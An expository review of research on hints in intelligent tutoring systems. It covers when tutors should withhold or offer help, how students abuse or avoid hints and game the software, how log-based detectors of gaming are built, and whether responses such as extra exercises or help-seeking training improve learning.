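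Novices are more likely to need the hint because they have a lower chance, p, of solving the problem alone. The threshold for p can also differ for them. It equals (hint − failing) ÷ (solving − failing), where each term is how much the student learns in that case, and a novice may learn more from a hint and less from a failure than other students do.

| Invented case | Solving alone | Failing alone | Hint | Withhold the hint if p is above |
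|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| A novice who learns more from a hint and nothing from failing | 0.20 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An experienced student who learns little from a hint | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| A student whose failure prepares her for a lesson | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0 (always withhold) |

With the original values, a student whose p stays at 0.05 would have about a 25% chance of learning the skill over ten problems alone and a 57% chance with hints. If a student takes two minutes to solve a step alone, four minutes to fail at it, and one and a half minutes to work from a hint, withholding the hint teaches more per minute only when p is above about two thirds.

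A tutor could estimate p from knowledge tracing. With the values in the earlier example, a student whose estimated knowledge is 0.30 has a 41% chance of getting the step right. An error would lower her chance on the next problem to about 31%. With the one-third threshold, the tutor would let her try the first problem alone and offer a hint on the second. This approach favors working alone slightly too much, because her chance of a correct answer includes lucky guesses, which probably teach her less than 0.20.

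Measuring how much a hint teaches is much harder. *Does help help?* (Beck, Chang and colleagues, 2008) compared three ways of estimating the effect of a tutor's help. In two of them, help appeared to make students learn less. The third, which Beck and colleagues consider the strongest, estimated students' knowledge together with the effect of help. It showed that help both got students through the current problem and taught them something for later ones. Students tend to get help with what they find hard, so a method that doesn't fully account for this can make useful help look harmful. Developers face a similar problem when they train a language-model tutor with a reward that penalizes giving away answers.

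### Delaying a lesson and refusing a hint

Kapur's studies compare different orders of instruction, so they may reveal little about help within a problem. In the football experiment, both groups got the full explanation, but the productive-failure group got it later. Kapur and Roll describe the method as delaying information, and they stress that it works when direct teaching follows. When a tutor refuses a hint about a bracket, the student may get no lesson afterwards.

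Some studies have varied the help students get while they work on a problem. The education news site MindShift describes one by Kapur and Katerine Bielaczyc in three Singapore schools. One group solved the problems with intensive help from a teacher. The other group worked together without the teacher's help and didn't solve them, but learned more. This is better evidence for withholding help, although the students could still talk to one another, and intensive teaching is much more help than a single hint.

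The wider evidence is less favourable to unaided problem solving. *From problem-solving to sensemaking* (2021) combined 118 comparisons between unaided problem solving before a lesson and other ways of preparing for it, including problem solving with support. The difference was very probably less than 0.2 SD. So before a lesson, trying something first seems to matter more than trying it without help.

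Ziegler, Trninic and Kapur (2021), in *Micro productive failure and the acquisition of algebraic procedural knowledge*, used short problems, closer in scale to a tutor's hints. They taught 85 sixth-graders to simplify algebraic expressions, and gave some of them problems before the instruction and others problems after it. The students who tried the problems first learned the procedure better than the others but did no better on concepts or transfer, the reverse of the usual pattern. This suggests that Kapur and Roll's exception for algebra may be too broad, but the experiment still varied only whether the problems came before or after instruction.

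The most direct comparison of hints is Sale and Muldner's *Learning with an algebra computer tutor*. They built two versions of a tutor for rearranging equations. One gave only general hints, such as which variable to move and how, and the other gave only bottom-out hints, which give the answer to a step. Undergraduates worked through the same twelve problems with one version or the other, and the 47 students in the analysis learned about the same amount with either. Students who asked for more hints tended to learn more, but only with the general-hint version. A study this small could easily miss a modest difference, and some students may have used the bottom-out hints as worked examples.

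Wood and Middleton (1975), as described by VanLehn et al. (2007), found a large difference between ways of teaching young children to assemble a puzzle. Children learned most when their tutors adjusted the help to give them just enough information to continue. Three tutors mostly showed the child how to assemble the whole puzzle and then asked the child to repeat it, which Wood and Middleton called "disastrous." The tutors chose their own methods, so they may also have differed in other ways, but the result fits the idea that the right amount of help changes from moment to moment.

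Together, these studies give good support for letting students attempt a problem before a lesson on it, but much weaker support for refusing a hint to a student who is stuck and has no lesson coming.

### Hints given and hints requested

When a hint would help, the tutor can offer it or wait for the student to ask. Waiting gives students time to find their own mistakes, but some guess repeatedly instead of asking. Razzaq and Heffernan (2010), in *Hints*, compared the two approaches in ASSISTments with 72 eighth-graders, 61 of whom completed both parts. Each student worked on two algebra topics, one where a hint appeared after every error and one where the student had to click a button to get a hint. They randomised the order of the topics and which kind of hint went with each.

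Students learned more when they had to ask for hints than when hints appeared automatically. Their scores rose by 13.7 percentage points from pretest to post-test, compared with 4 points for automatic hints. On a four-question test, those gains are about half a question and a sixth of a question. The effect was 0.35 SD, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.74, so it could be negligible or large.

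One possible reason is that an error doesn't reliably show that a student needs help. She may have made a slip that she would probably have noticed and corrected herself, in which case the hint took away useful practice. A tutor that waited for several errors, or used its estimate of her knowledge to decide when to help, might do better than the automatic hints in this experiment. Razzaq and Heffernan cite earlier work in which unrequested help benefited some students.

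The experiment also took only one class period, and the post-test repeated the pretest questions. The students had used hints on request all year, so the automatic ones may have confused them. Razzaq and Heffernan still recommend giving hints only on request if a designer has to choose one method.

The advantage came mainly from students who asked for many hints. Those who asked for few learned about the same either way. Razzaq and Heffernan suggest that the frequent askers may have known when a hint would be useful, while some others avoided help they needed. They did not test this explanation, and a student who requests many hints may also be clicking through to the answer.

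## How do students misuse a tutor's help, and what does it cost them?

Tutoring software records the time of every click, so its logs show which students skip to the answer. Around 2000, Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger examined the logs of a Cognitive Tutor for geometry. Each sequence of hints gave several levels of explanation before the "bottom-out" hint, which gave the answer. Students viewed 68% of the earlier levels for less than a second, too briefly to read a sentence. Yet even after three errors on the same step, when they plainly needed help, they asked for a hint only 34% of the time.

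Help abuse means asking for help in a way that avoids thinking, such as clicking through hints to reach the answer. Help avoidance means not asking for help when one needs it. The same student can do both within a minute. Aleven and Koedinger found that students tended to wait a long time before asking for a hint, and then to look only at the most specific one. A student who has tried 3x − 4, 3x + 4 and 3x − 7 may finally press the hint button and keep clicking until she sees 3x − 12.

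Designers of Cognitive Tutors introduced hints with several levels partly because students had overused a feature that gave the answer on demand, according to Baker, Corbett and colleagues in *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004). A student who wanted only the answer then needed a few more clicks to get it.

### Counting misuse

Estimates of how often students misuse help vary widely, partly because researchers count it differently. LearnLab's *Help abuse* reports two figures from one geometry unit that Aleven and colleagues studied in 2006. Students abused hints on 36% of their actions, but on only 14% when a run of rapid requests counted as a single action. Both figures can be right. Suppose 36 of every 100 actions are abuse, and they come in about ten runs of three or four clicks each. Counting each run once leaves about 74 actions, and ten of those are 14%. The lower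 figure is closer to how often students decided to skip ahead, because the higher one partly depends on how many levels of hints the designers included.

The definition of misuse can matter even more. In *Toward Tutoring Help Seeking* (2004), Aleven, McLaren and colleagues wrote 57 rules describing good and bad uses of help and applied them to existing logs. The rules classed 72% of student actions as unproductive. They were probably too strict, and the group later revised them. *Towards Tutoring Metacognition*, by Roll, Aleven and colleagues, describes a 2005 study in which the revised rules classed 17% of actions as errors. Some students in that study were getting feedback on how they used help, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the change in the rules probably explains much of the drop.

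Skipping to the answer was common under any of these definitions. Education Week (2011) reports that, in the same line of research, a group of 10th- and 11th-graders using the ordinary tutor went straight through to the answer on 70% of their clicks on the help button.

Students also avoid help outside geometry. Ranganathan, in a thesis at Arizona State University, asked students to think aloud while they solved physics problems with the tutor Andes. When they made an error, they often guessed repeatedly instead of clicking for a hint, and this "hint refusal" accounted for a large part of the time they spent floundering. *Unproductive Help-seeking in Programming* (2020) describes help avoidance and help abuse among beginners using a programming environment with automated hints.

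Three errors on a step are better evidence that a student is avoiding help than one error, which may be only a slip. The timing may matter too. Fancsali (2018), in *Intelligent Instructional Hand Offs*, cites a study of a genetics tutor in which avoiding help early in a problem sequence was more strongly linked to weak "robust" learning, the kind that lasts or transfers, than avoiding it later. Early on, a student knows least and has most of her practice ahead of her, so a misunderstanding that a hint could have cleared up may affect her work on many later problems.

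### Gaming the system

Students can also get answers from a tutor without asking for help. If the tutor immediately marks each entry right or wrong, a student can type 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on until one is accepted, or click every box in a multiple-choice question. Researchers call both this and help abuse "gaming the system", which means getting correct answers by exploiting the tutor's hints or feedback instead of thinking about the material.

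The behaviour is much older than its name. *Gaming the System*, Ryan Baker's review of eight years of his own research, traces the first report to 1973, when students were working at teletype machines. Some researchers later called it "sleazing," a word they got from a high-school student. Baker wanted a less insulting term and held a contest, which Desney Tan won with "gaming the system." The term also separates the behaviour from cheating, since a student who games the tutor breaks no rule and only does what the software allows.

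Even when a tutor requires mastery, a patient student can game it and finish the course without learning much. Answers found by clicking through hints or guessing repeatedly earn no credit towards mastery, which should make gaming pointless, but Baker and colleagues point out two ways around this. The tutor eventually runs out of new problems and repeats old ones, whose answers the student may remember. Teachers also move students on to the next lesson so that they don't fall too far behind the class.

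Baker and colleagues measured how common gaming was, and how it related to learning, in five middle-school classes near a city in the northeastern United States. Seventy students, aged about 12 to 14, completed the study. They watched a presentation on scatterplots, took a pre-test, worked with a Cognitive Tutor for two class periods and then took a post-test. During the tutor sessions, an observer watched one student at a time for 20 seconds, in an order fixed before class, looking from the corner of an eye so the student wouldn't notice. The observers made 563 observations, about eight per student, and sorted each into one of six categories, such as working, talking about something else, or gaming.

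Students were working or talking about the work 82% of the time. They chatted about other things 11% of the time and gamed the system 3% of the time. Observers saw 24% of the students game the system at least once and 41% chat about other things at least once.

Although gaming was rare, it predicted post-test scores better than any other kind of off-task behaviour. Its correlation with those scores was −0.38, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Scores on the pre-test (0.32) and an end-of-course test (0.36) correlated about as strongly with the post-test, but positively. The correlation for chatting was only −0.19, which could easily have arisen by chance, and staring into space had almost none. When Baker and colleagues adjusted for the pre-test and the end-of-course test, the correlation for gaming weakened only slightly, to −0.34.

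This is surprising if students learn in proportion to the time they spend working, because a minute of gaming should then reduce learning about as much as a minute of chatting, and students spent much less time gaming. One explanation from Baker and colleagues is that students game on the steps they find hardest. Gaming lets them skip those steps, whereas students who stop to chat still face them when they return to work.

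Because gaming is quick, its share of a student's time can also understate how much practice she loses. Suppose a lesson has 40 steps. She spends 30 seconds on each of 35 and games the other five in five seconds each, so gaming takes up about 2% of her time. If those five were the only steps she didn't already know how to do, she has skipped everything the lesson could have taught her.

### Does gaming cause low scores?

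Students who gamed were weaker to begin with, so their low scores might have had little to do with gaming. To check this, Baker and colleagues picked out the eight students whom observers had seen gaming more than 10% of the time. All eight had scored 17% or less on the pre-test, so the fair comparison is with the 24 students who scored in that range and never gamed.

| Group | Students | Average pre-test | Average post-test |
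|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed frequently | 8 | 8% | 44% |
| Never gamed, equally low pre-test | 24 | 7% | 68% |
| Never gamed, all | 53 | 49% | 78% |

Weak students who gamed the tutor and weak students who never did started with almost the same scores but finished 24 points apart. The weak students who never gamed nearly caught up with non-gamers as a whole, many of whom had started far ahead of them. So low prior knowledge alone does not explain why the gamers did badly.

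The gap is strikingly large, but eight students are very few. The p-value for the comparison was 0.10, which means that a gap at least this big would turn up about one time in ten if there were no true difference between the two kinds of student. Researchers usually require one in twenty or less. The correlation of −0.38 was calculated from all 70 students and is much less likely to be due to chance.

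The line between frequent and occasional gamers was also rough. Three per cent of 563 observations is about 17, and 17 students gamed at least once, so observers can have caught most of them only once. One sighting in eight observations put a student above the 10% line but one in ten did not, so some of the "frequent" gamers may just have been observed fewer times. Random errors like this tend to hide a relationship rather than create one, so the true link between gaming and learning could be stronger than the study found. But we can't tell from the table how much gaming it takes to do harm.

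Baker, Roll and colleagues, in *Do Performance Goals Lead Students to Game the System?* (2005), repeated the scatterplot lesson with 102 students and used a gaming detector, a program that estimated from the logs how often each student gamed. The detector distinguished two kinds of gaming that had looked identical to human observers. Students who did one kind still learned the material, but those who did the other, "harmful" kind, which tended to occur on the hardest steps, did not. Harmful gaming was again associated with lower post-test scores after adjustment for the pre-test (p = 0.02), while the other kind was not. Some of that association is built in, because the researchers had defined harmful gaming by the students' failure to learn. The more useful result is that some gaming seems not to reduce learning, perhaps because the student already knows the step and is skipping tedious work.

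If gaming itself reduces learning, students should learn less of the skills they game. In 2009 Mihaela Cocea, Arnon Hershkovitz and Baker compared an immediate effect, where a student learns less from the step she games, with an aggregate effect, where she learns less overall because she gets through less practice. Gaming tended to have the immediate effect, while off-task behaviour such as chatting tended to have the aggregate one. This is consistent with the idea that a student who games a step misses the practice in it, but it does not prove it, because she may choose to game the steps she would have learned least from anyway.

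Maria Ofelia San Pedro and colleagues followed ASSISTments users from middle school into college and found that those who had gamed the tutor more were less likely to major in science or technology. Gaming looks much more like a symptom than a cause here. Skipping a few steps at 13 is very unlikely to determine what somebody studies at 19, and students who dislike mathematics are more likely both to game a mathematics tutor and to choose another subject.

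An attempt to change students' behaviour provides some of the best evidence that the short-term harm, too, is partly a symptom. In Roll and colleagues' study, students who made more errors in using help gained less from pre-test to post-test (a correlation of −0.42). Yet when a program called the Help Tutor got students to use hints more carefully, they learned no more geometry than students without it. One explanation Roll and colleagues consider is that students who don't care about geometry both misuse hints and learn little, and that getting them to click more slowly doesn't make them more interested.

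Gaming the tutor probably reduces how much a student learns. But the correlation of −0.38 doesn't measure how much she would gain if the tutor stopped her, because part of it comes from whatever made her want to skip the step.

### Why students do it

The 2004 study gives little support to the idea that boredom causes gaming. If gamers had no interest in the material, they should also have spent more time chatting or staring into space. The eight frequent gamers did such things 15% of the time, compared with 14% for students who never gamed. The gamers talked to the teacher and their classmates about the work more than others did. They may have been collecting answers from people as well as from the software, or the teacher may have gone over to them after seeing them game.

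Baker and colleagues were left with two hypotheses. Gamers might have performance goals, meaning that they cared more about doing well than about learning. Or early failures might have convinced them that they couldn't succeed by trying. In the 2005 study, Baker, Roll and colleagues gave students a questionnaire. They tested the first hypothesis directly, with items such as whether students would rather have problems they were good at or problems they would learn a lot from. They tested a version of the second by asking students how anxious they were.

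Neither performance goals nor anxiety was clearly related to gaming. Students with performance goals worked slightly more slowly than others, made fewer errors and learned about as much. Perhaps they avoided guessing because they wanted to get each step right. Students who gamed in the harmful way tended to dislike computers and the tutor, but those correlations were only about −0.2, so attitudes to computers explain about 4% of the variation in gaming. The questionnaire had only one or two items on each subject, which makes the absence of a clear link with anxiety less convincing.

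The researchers suggest three reasons why a student who dislikes the tutor might game it. She may not believe a computer's hints can teach her anything, and so use them only to get the answer. She may feel that the computer doesn't care whether she learns, and so see no reason to care herself. Or she may be gaming the tutor as a way to refuse to work without the teacher noticing. The researchers couldn't tell from the study which of these reasons applied.

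*University students' achievement goals and help-seeking strategies* (2014) did find a link between students' goals and how they used a tutor, which it sorted into five strategies. Students who worried about failing to learn everything they could were more likely to click through the help. Those who worried about doing worse than others were more likely to go directly to the solution. Both goals are about avoiding a bad outcome, and the 2005 questionnaire did not measure such goals separately, so the two studies may conflict less than they seem to. University students may also have different reasons from 13-year-olds for using help in these ways.

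Some misuse follows from what students believe about hints. Roll and colleagues list beliefs that would lead a student to avoid help, such as "only weak people ask for help" and "asking for hints will always reduce my skill level." The second belief is partly right, because knowledge tracing, which estimates a student's skill, counts a hint request on the first attempt as an error. But after three errors, asking for a hint can't lower that estimate further, and the geometry students still asked only a third of the time at that point.

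Other students may know how to use a hint but decide not to. *LearnLab's Roll help seeking principle* suggests that they are choosing an immediate benefit over a distant one. Getting the correct answer lets them finish the problem now, while reading three levels of explanation helps them only later, if at all. A teacher who explains how to use hints won't change that choice. The assignment may even encourage it, since a student whose homework mark depends on finishing has a good reason to finish quickly.

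Gaming also depends on the lesson and the setting. Baker describes a 2009 study that listed 79 ways tutor lessons can differ and found a set of related features that predicted a considerable part of the variation in gaming. He also recalls a colleague who wondered why anyone would study gaming, because students in her laboratory stopped when she told them to. In classrooms, students typically stopped when the teacher asked but started again as soon as the teacher walked away. Baker concludes that later research has supported a senior colleague's warning that gaming would have many causes.

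### Do hints teach anything?

Another explanation for the Help Tutor's result may be that hints teach little even when students read them properly. If so, reading them more carefully won't raise scores, and a student who clicks past them has lost less than it seems.

A student who skips the early hints may also be doing something sensible if she treats the bottom-out hint as a small worked example. A beginner who finds "the 3 multiplies both terms" too abstract might do better to see 3x − 12 and work out where the 12 came from. Shih, Koedinger and Scheines, in *A Response Time Model for Bottom-Out Hints as Worked Examples* (2008), looked for students who used bottom-out hints this way. They reasoned that such a student would spend time thinking about the hint before typing the answer or just after.

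The logs don't record thinking, so they had to estimate it. A student may copy the answer at once and think about it only when the next step is already on the screen, in which case the log counts her thinking as time on the next step. Their estimate for each student has two parts:

time spent thinking about the hint = (A − E) + (B − N)

- A is how long she usually takes to enter the right answer after a bottom-out hint
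- E is the time she needs just to type an answer, about one second
- B is how long she usually takes over the next entry
- N is how long that entry usually takes her when she did the previous step without a bottom-out hint

If A is 9 seconds, E is 1, B is 14 and N is 10, she spends about 8 seconds on the hint before answering and 4 afterwards, for a total of 12. Shih and colleagues used medians because an average would have been distorted by a few very long pauses, including one of more than 25 minutes.

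Among 18 students using the ordinary geometry tutor, those who spent longer thinking about bottom-out hints gained more from pre-test to post-test (a correlation of 0.48). The correlation between total working time and gain was only 0.23. In a second group of 19 students, who also had to name the theorem behind each correct answer, the correlation between thinking time and gain was 0.41. Thinking time was almost unrelated to pre-test scores in both groups, so the students who thought longer were not simply those who already knew more geometry.

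The groups were tiny, and by the standard formula the 95% confidence intervals run from about 0.02 to 0.77 for the first correlation and from −0.05 to 0.73 for the second. Conscientious students might also linger over hints but learn more for other reasons. Still, the results were similar in both groups, and they complicate the figures for help abuse. LearnLab observes that students who click rapidly through a sequence of hints typically stop and study the last one for some time. A count of rapid clicks doesn't distinguish these students, who may be learning from the hint, from those who copy the answer and move on.

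How much a student already knows seems to matter too. In 2014 Ido Roll and colleagues examined whether students who asked for help on a step did better on later steps that needed the same skill, and found that hints helped at medium levels of skill. Hints would do little for a student who can nearly always do the step already. A weak student may not be able to use a hint, because it usually states a rule in terms she has to understand first. "Multiply each term inside the bracket" is not much use to somebody who isn't sure what a term is. A tutor that gives the most hints to the weakest students may therefore be giving many of them to students who can't use them.

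In *Help Helps, but only so Much* (2016), Aleven, Roll and colleagues, who had built the Help Tutor, wrote that on-request hints explaining a principle were less important than they had once believed, although they still recommended including them. They now thought that help works only when students make sense of it. In the bracket example, the student would have to connect the general rule to the line in front of her, see why her −4 should have been −12, and be able to say what would change if the 3 were a 5. Asking for a hint at the right moment and reading it for long enough only give her the chance to do this.

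This view fits the Help Tutor's failure to improve learning. Its rules could check whether a student had left a hint on the screen long enough to read it, but not how she used it. Roll and colleagues also review earlier experiments that support this view, in which changes to the content of help often worked when they made students reflect more. In one, hints that explained a principle worked better than hints that gave instructions. In another, a solved example of a similar problem seemed to teach more than ordinary hints. However, Alexander Renkl found that giving students an explanation sometimes makes them less inclined to explain the material to themselves.

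A tutor can require explanations, as the geometry tutor did when it had the second group name a theorem after each answer. Shih and colleagues checked whether this led students to think longer about bottom-out hints as they went through the material, and found no reliable difference on average. Some students began to spend longer on the hints, and they tended to gain more, but only 15 students had enough data for the comparison.

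## Can software detect gaming of the tutor, and does responding to it help?

Students tend to resume gaming once a teacher walks away. A gaming detector runs whenever the tutor does, so it could prompt a response every time a student games, but it has to distinguish gaming from ordinary quick work using only the log.

### Getting the labels

To build a detector, researchers need examples that a person has already judged. Baker's group first used its classroom observations, which showed roughly how often each student gamed but not which clicks were gaming.

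Baker and Adriana de Carvalho later had experts read the logs instead, in the form of text replays. A text replay lists the actions in a short stretch of a student's log, with the time of each action, what she entered and how the tutor marked it. Suppose a student enters 3x − 4 and 3x + 4 within two seconds, clicks through three hints in three more, and then immediately enters 3x − 12. An expert would very likely label that as gaming. If she had waited 25 seconds before the last entry, the expert would find it harder to choose a label, because she might have been studying the hint. Baker found that text replays were about 40 times faster than classroom observation, and that detectors trained on them seemed to work better.

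Even experts disagree about some clips. Paquette, Baker and colleagues (2015), in *Cross-System Transfer of Machine Learned and Knowledge Engineered Models*, used 600 clips from the scatterplot lesson that two experts had read separately. One expert labelled 29 clips as gaming and the other 33, but they agreed on only 19. Researchers usually report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

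kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two experts' labels give a kappa of roughly 0.6, although the experts agreed on about 96% of the clips. That percentage is high mainly because gaming is rare. In a larger set of 10,397 clips from an algebra tutor, an expert labelled 6.8% as gaming, so a detector that never flagged anything would have agreed with her 93% of the time and had a kappa of 0.

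### Fitted models and hand-written rules

In *Detecting When Students Game The System, Across Tutor Subjects and Classroom Cohorts*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues describe a detector fitted to classroom observations. It uses 26 features of each action and its history, such as how long the action took and how many errors the student had already made on that skill. It estimates whether each action was gaming, then combines these estimates into the proportion of each student's actions that were gaming. During training, the researchers compared these proportions with what the observers had seen. They trained this version to find only the students whose gaming was associated with poor learning.

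The detector scored 0.85 on A′ (A-prime), a measure of accuracy. A′ is the probability that the detector, given one student who gamed harmfully and one who never gamed, correctly identifies which one gamed. Random guessing would score 0.5.

Paquette's group instead tried to write down how an expert recognises gaming. They coded clips with her, listened to her think aloud and interviewed her. From this they listed 19 cues, such as a pause too short for thinking or two similar answers in a row, and combined them into 13 patterns of two to four actions. In one pattern, a student gets a step wrong, quickly tries the same answer on a different step, and gets that wrong too. Any clip that contains one of the patterns counts as gaming.

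On clips set aside for testing, these rules reached a kappa of 0.33, compared with 0.24 for an earlier machine-learned detector for the same tutor. The researchers then used an algorithm to search for new patterns built from the expert's cues, which raised kappa to 0.48, still below the agreement between two experts.

### New students and new lessons

A detector may do well in testing because it has picked up the habits of particular students. Baker warns that testing it on new actions by the same students won't reveal this. Testing on new students is better, and testing on new classes or lessons can be better still. His group's detector did reasonably well with new students but failed on a new lesson:

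| Trained on | Tested on | A′ |
|---|---|---|
| Scatterplot lesson, 2003 students | Same lesson and students | 0.85 |
| Scatterplot lesson, 2003 students | Scatterplot lesson, 2004 students | 0.76 |
| Scatterplot lesson, 2004 students | Same lesson and students | 0.92 |
| Scatterplot lesson, 2004 students | Geometry lesson, 2004 students | 0.55 |
| Geometry lesson, 2004 students | Same lesson and students | 0.80 |
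| Geometry lesson, 2004 students | Scatterplot lesson, 2004 students | 0.53 |

An A′ of 0.76 on a new year group is encouraging, because the 2004 students gamed 88% more often than the 2003 students and the researchers had seen students teach one another new ways to do it. The scores of 0.55 and 0.53 are no better than guessing. The logs showed different signs of gaming in the two lessons, although observers had noticed no real difference in how students gamed them. In the scatterplot lesson, the clearest signs were runs of quick actions and a high rate of errors on pop-up menus. In the geometry lesson, they were repeated requests for help, especially on skills the student had often got wrong.

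Paquette and colleagues note that researchers later got machine-learned detectors to work across lessons of the same tutor. Their own question was whether a detector could move to a different tutor without any retraining. They took the detectors built for the algebra tutor and applied them to the scatterplot lesson, which runs on the same platform, and to ASSISTments, which doesn't. The kappas for three of the detectors were:

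| Detector | Algebra tutor | Scatterplot lesson | ASSISTments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Machine-learned patterns | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Machine-learned counts of cues | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The machine-learned patterns had a clear advantage on the algebra tutor but not on the other two, so part of that advantage was probably specific to the algebra tutor. In ASSISTments, a student who gets a problem right first time enters only the final answer, so a clip may contain a single action and no sequence to recognise.

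Jason Walonoski and Neil Heffernan built a detector specifically for ASSISTments in 2006, but it reached a kappa of only 0.18 on new data. A 2013 detector for the same system reached 0.37. The researchers tested these detectors on different data, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that rules from one tutor can be a usable starting point for another and that a detector built for the new tutor can do better.

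A detector can agree with experts and still flag gaming that is unrelated to learning. *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection* reports that this happened when a previously validated detector was applied to experiments with an algebra tutor. The experimental conditions differed in ways that may have changed how all the students behaved. The paper proposes estimating how far each student departs from what is normal in the same context, because three quick clicks mean less on a page where most students click quickly.

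### How often a flag is right

Even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong most of the time when it flags something, because gaming is rare. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 3% of actions are gaming, and that a detector catches 60% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 actions:

- 30 are gaming, and the detector flags 18 of them
- 970 are not gaming, and the detector flags about 48 of them

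So the detector flags about 66 actions, and only 18 of those flags, or 27%, are right. It still classifies 94% of actions correctly, and its kappa would be about 0.35, similar to that of the hand-written rules on the algebra tutor.

A tutor that took away hints or marks after every flag would therefore penalise nearly three innocent actions for each gaming one. Many of the innocent actions would probably come from students who work fast or make a lot of honest mistakes, and the second group may need the hints most. At that rate, a response does more good than harm only if it helps a gaming student at least 2.7 times as much as it harms an innocent one. A short extra question might meet that standard, because a student who didn't need it loses only a minute, but a lower mark almost certainly wouldn't.

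The tutor could wait for a second flag before responding. Suppose two actions in a row are either both gaming or both innocent, and the detector's errors on them are independent. Two flags would then be right about 82% of the time, but the detector would flag both actions in only 36% of the gaming pairs. In practice the errors wouldn't be independent, because a student who types fast would get one false flag after another.

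Penalties also give students a reason to learn what sets off the detector. A student who knows that rapid clicks count against her can wait a few seconds between them without thinking any more than before. Baker and colleagues warn that a detector will quickly stop working if students gain by fooling it, and they argue that the response should make using the tutor properly worthwhile for students.

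### Scooter and the extra exercises

In 2006, Baker's group responded to gaming by adding an animated dog called Scooter to a Cognitive Tutor. According to *Effect of Gamification on Gamers*, by Vanacore, Gurung and colleagues, Scooter exaggerated a teacher's reactions, looking pleased when students made an effort and frustrated when they gamed. Students who had gamed a step also got extra exercises on the material they had skipped.

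Students gamed less with Scooter than without it. Those who received many of the extra exercises also learned considerably more than gaming students usually did in the comparison group or in earlier studies. But the exercises went to students the detector had flagged, not to a random group, so it is hard to say how much those students would have learned without the exercises. Still, the result is more encouraging because frequent gamers normally learn less than other students.

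The experiment tested the dog and the exercises together, so we can't tell from it which of them mattered. The exercises are the more likely cause of any extra learning, because they gave students the practice they had missed. They also do little harm when the software wrongly flags a student for gaming.

### Making help slower to reach

A tutor can also discourage gaming without detecting it, by delaying hints. In 2005 Charles Murray and Kurt VanLehn advised students to ask for hints only when they needed them, and delayed each hint by ten seconds. According to Vanacore and colleagues' summary, students used fewer hints and did about as well overall. Students with little prior knowledge seemed to do somewhat better, but the study was small and the difference was not quite statistically significant. In *Closing the Loop*, Baker cites the same experiment as evidence that students respond to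 prevention by finding new ways to game.

Vanacore and colleagues had much more data, from a randomised trial in ten schools in the southeastern United States. Seventh-graders spent nine half-hour sessions on algebra. Some used ASSISTments with hints and feedback available immediately, and others did the same problems but got no hints or feedback until the end of each problem set. The rest used one of two algebra programs with features borrowed from games.

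The researchers wanted to know whether the delay helped students who tended to game. They could observe gaming only in the group with immediate help, because the other groups had no immediate hints to abuse. So they used a statistical model to estimate, from what they knew about each student before the trial, who in the other groups would have gamed if given immediate help. Students unlikely to game learned more with immediate help, while those likely to game may have learned more with the delay.

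If this result is right, the best timing differs between students in the same class, and delaying help for everyone would help some students learn but hinder others. The evidence that delay helps students who game the tutor is tentative, partly because it relies on the model's estimate of how students would have behaved in a condition they never experienced. The delay also lasted for a whole problem set and covered feedback as well as hints, so the result is little evidence about the effect of a ten-second wait.

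The game-like programs gave mixed results. One raised scores regardless of how likely students were to game, and the other harmed the students most likely to do so. Vanacore and colleagues also review a separate 2021 study by Richey and colleagues, in which students gamed less and learned more with a game-like tutor. The reduction in gaming statistically accounted for the whole gain. This is some of the best evidence that less gaming can mean more learning, but the game-like tutor may have changed students' effort in ways that separately reduced gaming and raised scores.

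In two other studies, students saw graphs of their own behaviour. The graphs reduced gaming, but neither study measured the effect on learning. Baker came to prefer changing the lessons themselves, which avoids accusing students of gaming. In *Closing the Loop*, he proposed removing the features that his group had linked to gaming, so that fewer students would want to game.

### Teaching students to use help

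Roll, Aleven and their colleagues hoped students would learn to use help well and keep doing so after the tutor stopped reminding them. Their Help Tutor compared each student's actions with a model of good help-seeking, which by then had about 80 rules. When a student departed from the model, for instance by clicking past a hint too fast to read it, the program showed a message recommending what to do instead but did not block the click.

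Roll and colleagues tested this in two classroom studies, using an ordinary geometry tutor for comparison. The first, in 2005, had 60 students and used the Help Tutor alone. The second, in 2006, had 84 students. It added a short classroom lesson, with a video, on using help, and sessions in which students judged how well they knew a skill before practising it.

The second study did produce a lasting change. In the month after using the Help Tutor, students read a hint for 12 seconds on average before asking for the next one, compared with 8 seconds in the other group. They also seemed to click less far into the hints, although that difference was not quite significant. The improvements became reliable only after students had used the Help Tutor in two geometry units.

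Students in the second study also got better at answering questions about what to do in a given situation, such as when the tutor rejects an answer they believe is right. But they used the optional hints on a paper test no better than the comparison group did. Students did not learn more geometry in either study.

Besides poor motivation and a failure to think about the hints, Roll and colleagues consider two other explanations. One is that the rules might have targeted the wrong behaviour, but they doubt this because students who broke the rules more often learned less. Poor motivation could also produce that correlation, which weakens their argument.

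The change in behaviour might instead have been too small to affect scores. But the researchers would then have expected the Help Tutor group to do at least slightly better, and the two groups scored almost the same in all three units tested.

Roll and colleagues also found that students used hints more carefully but did not become much more careful about their attempts at an answer, which may help explain the result. They suggest that students who were busy with a problem paid no attention to the messages until they got stuck. So the Help Tutor may not have reduced hasty guessing much.

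Scooter and the Help Tutor responded to similar behaviour, but only Scooter gave students more practice on what they had skipped. No experiment has compared the two directly, but their results suggest that a tutor should respond to gaming mainly by giving students the practice they missed, since better use of hints did not raise scores by itself.

### From clicks to conversation

In a chat with a language-model tutor, a student's words can show what kind of help she wants. "Why is it −12 and not −4?" is a different request from "just give me x", whereas two clicks on a hint button look the same. *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming* (2025) uses an older distinction from research on help-seeking between instrumental requests, for just enough help to continue, and executive requests, for somebody else to do the work.

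But a chat log also lacks much of what the earlier detectors used. A Cognitive Tutor marks every step right or wrong and links it to a skill, so a detector can count a student's errors on that skill. A chat log has neither the marks nor the links to skills unless somebody adds them. A chat also has no fixed sequence of hints to click through, and a student can get a whole solution with one message. If she pastes in only an equation, it isn't clear whether she wants the answer or an explanation.

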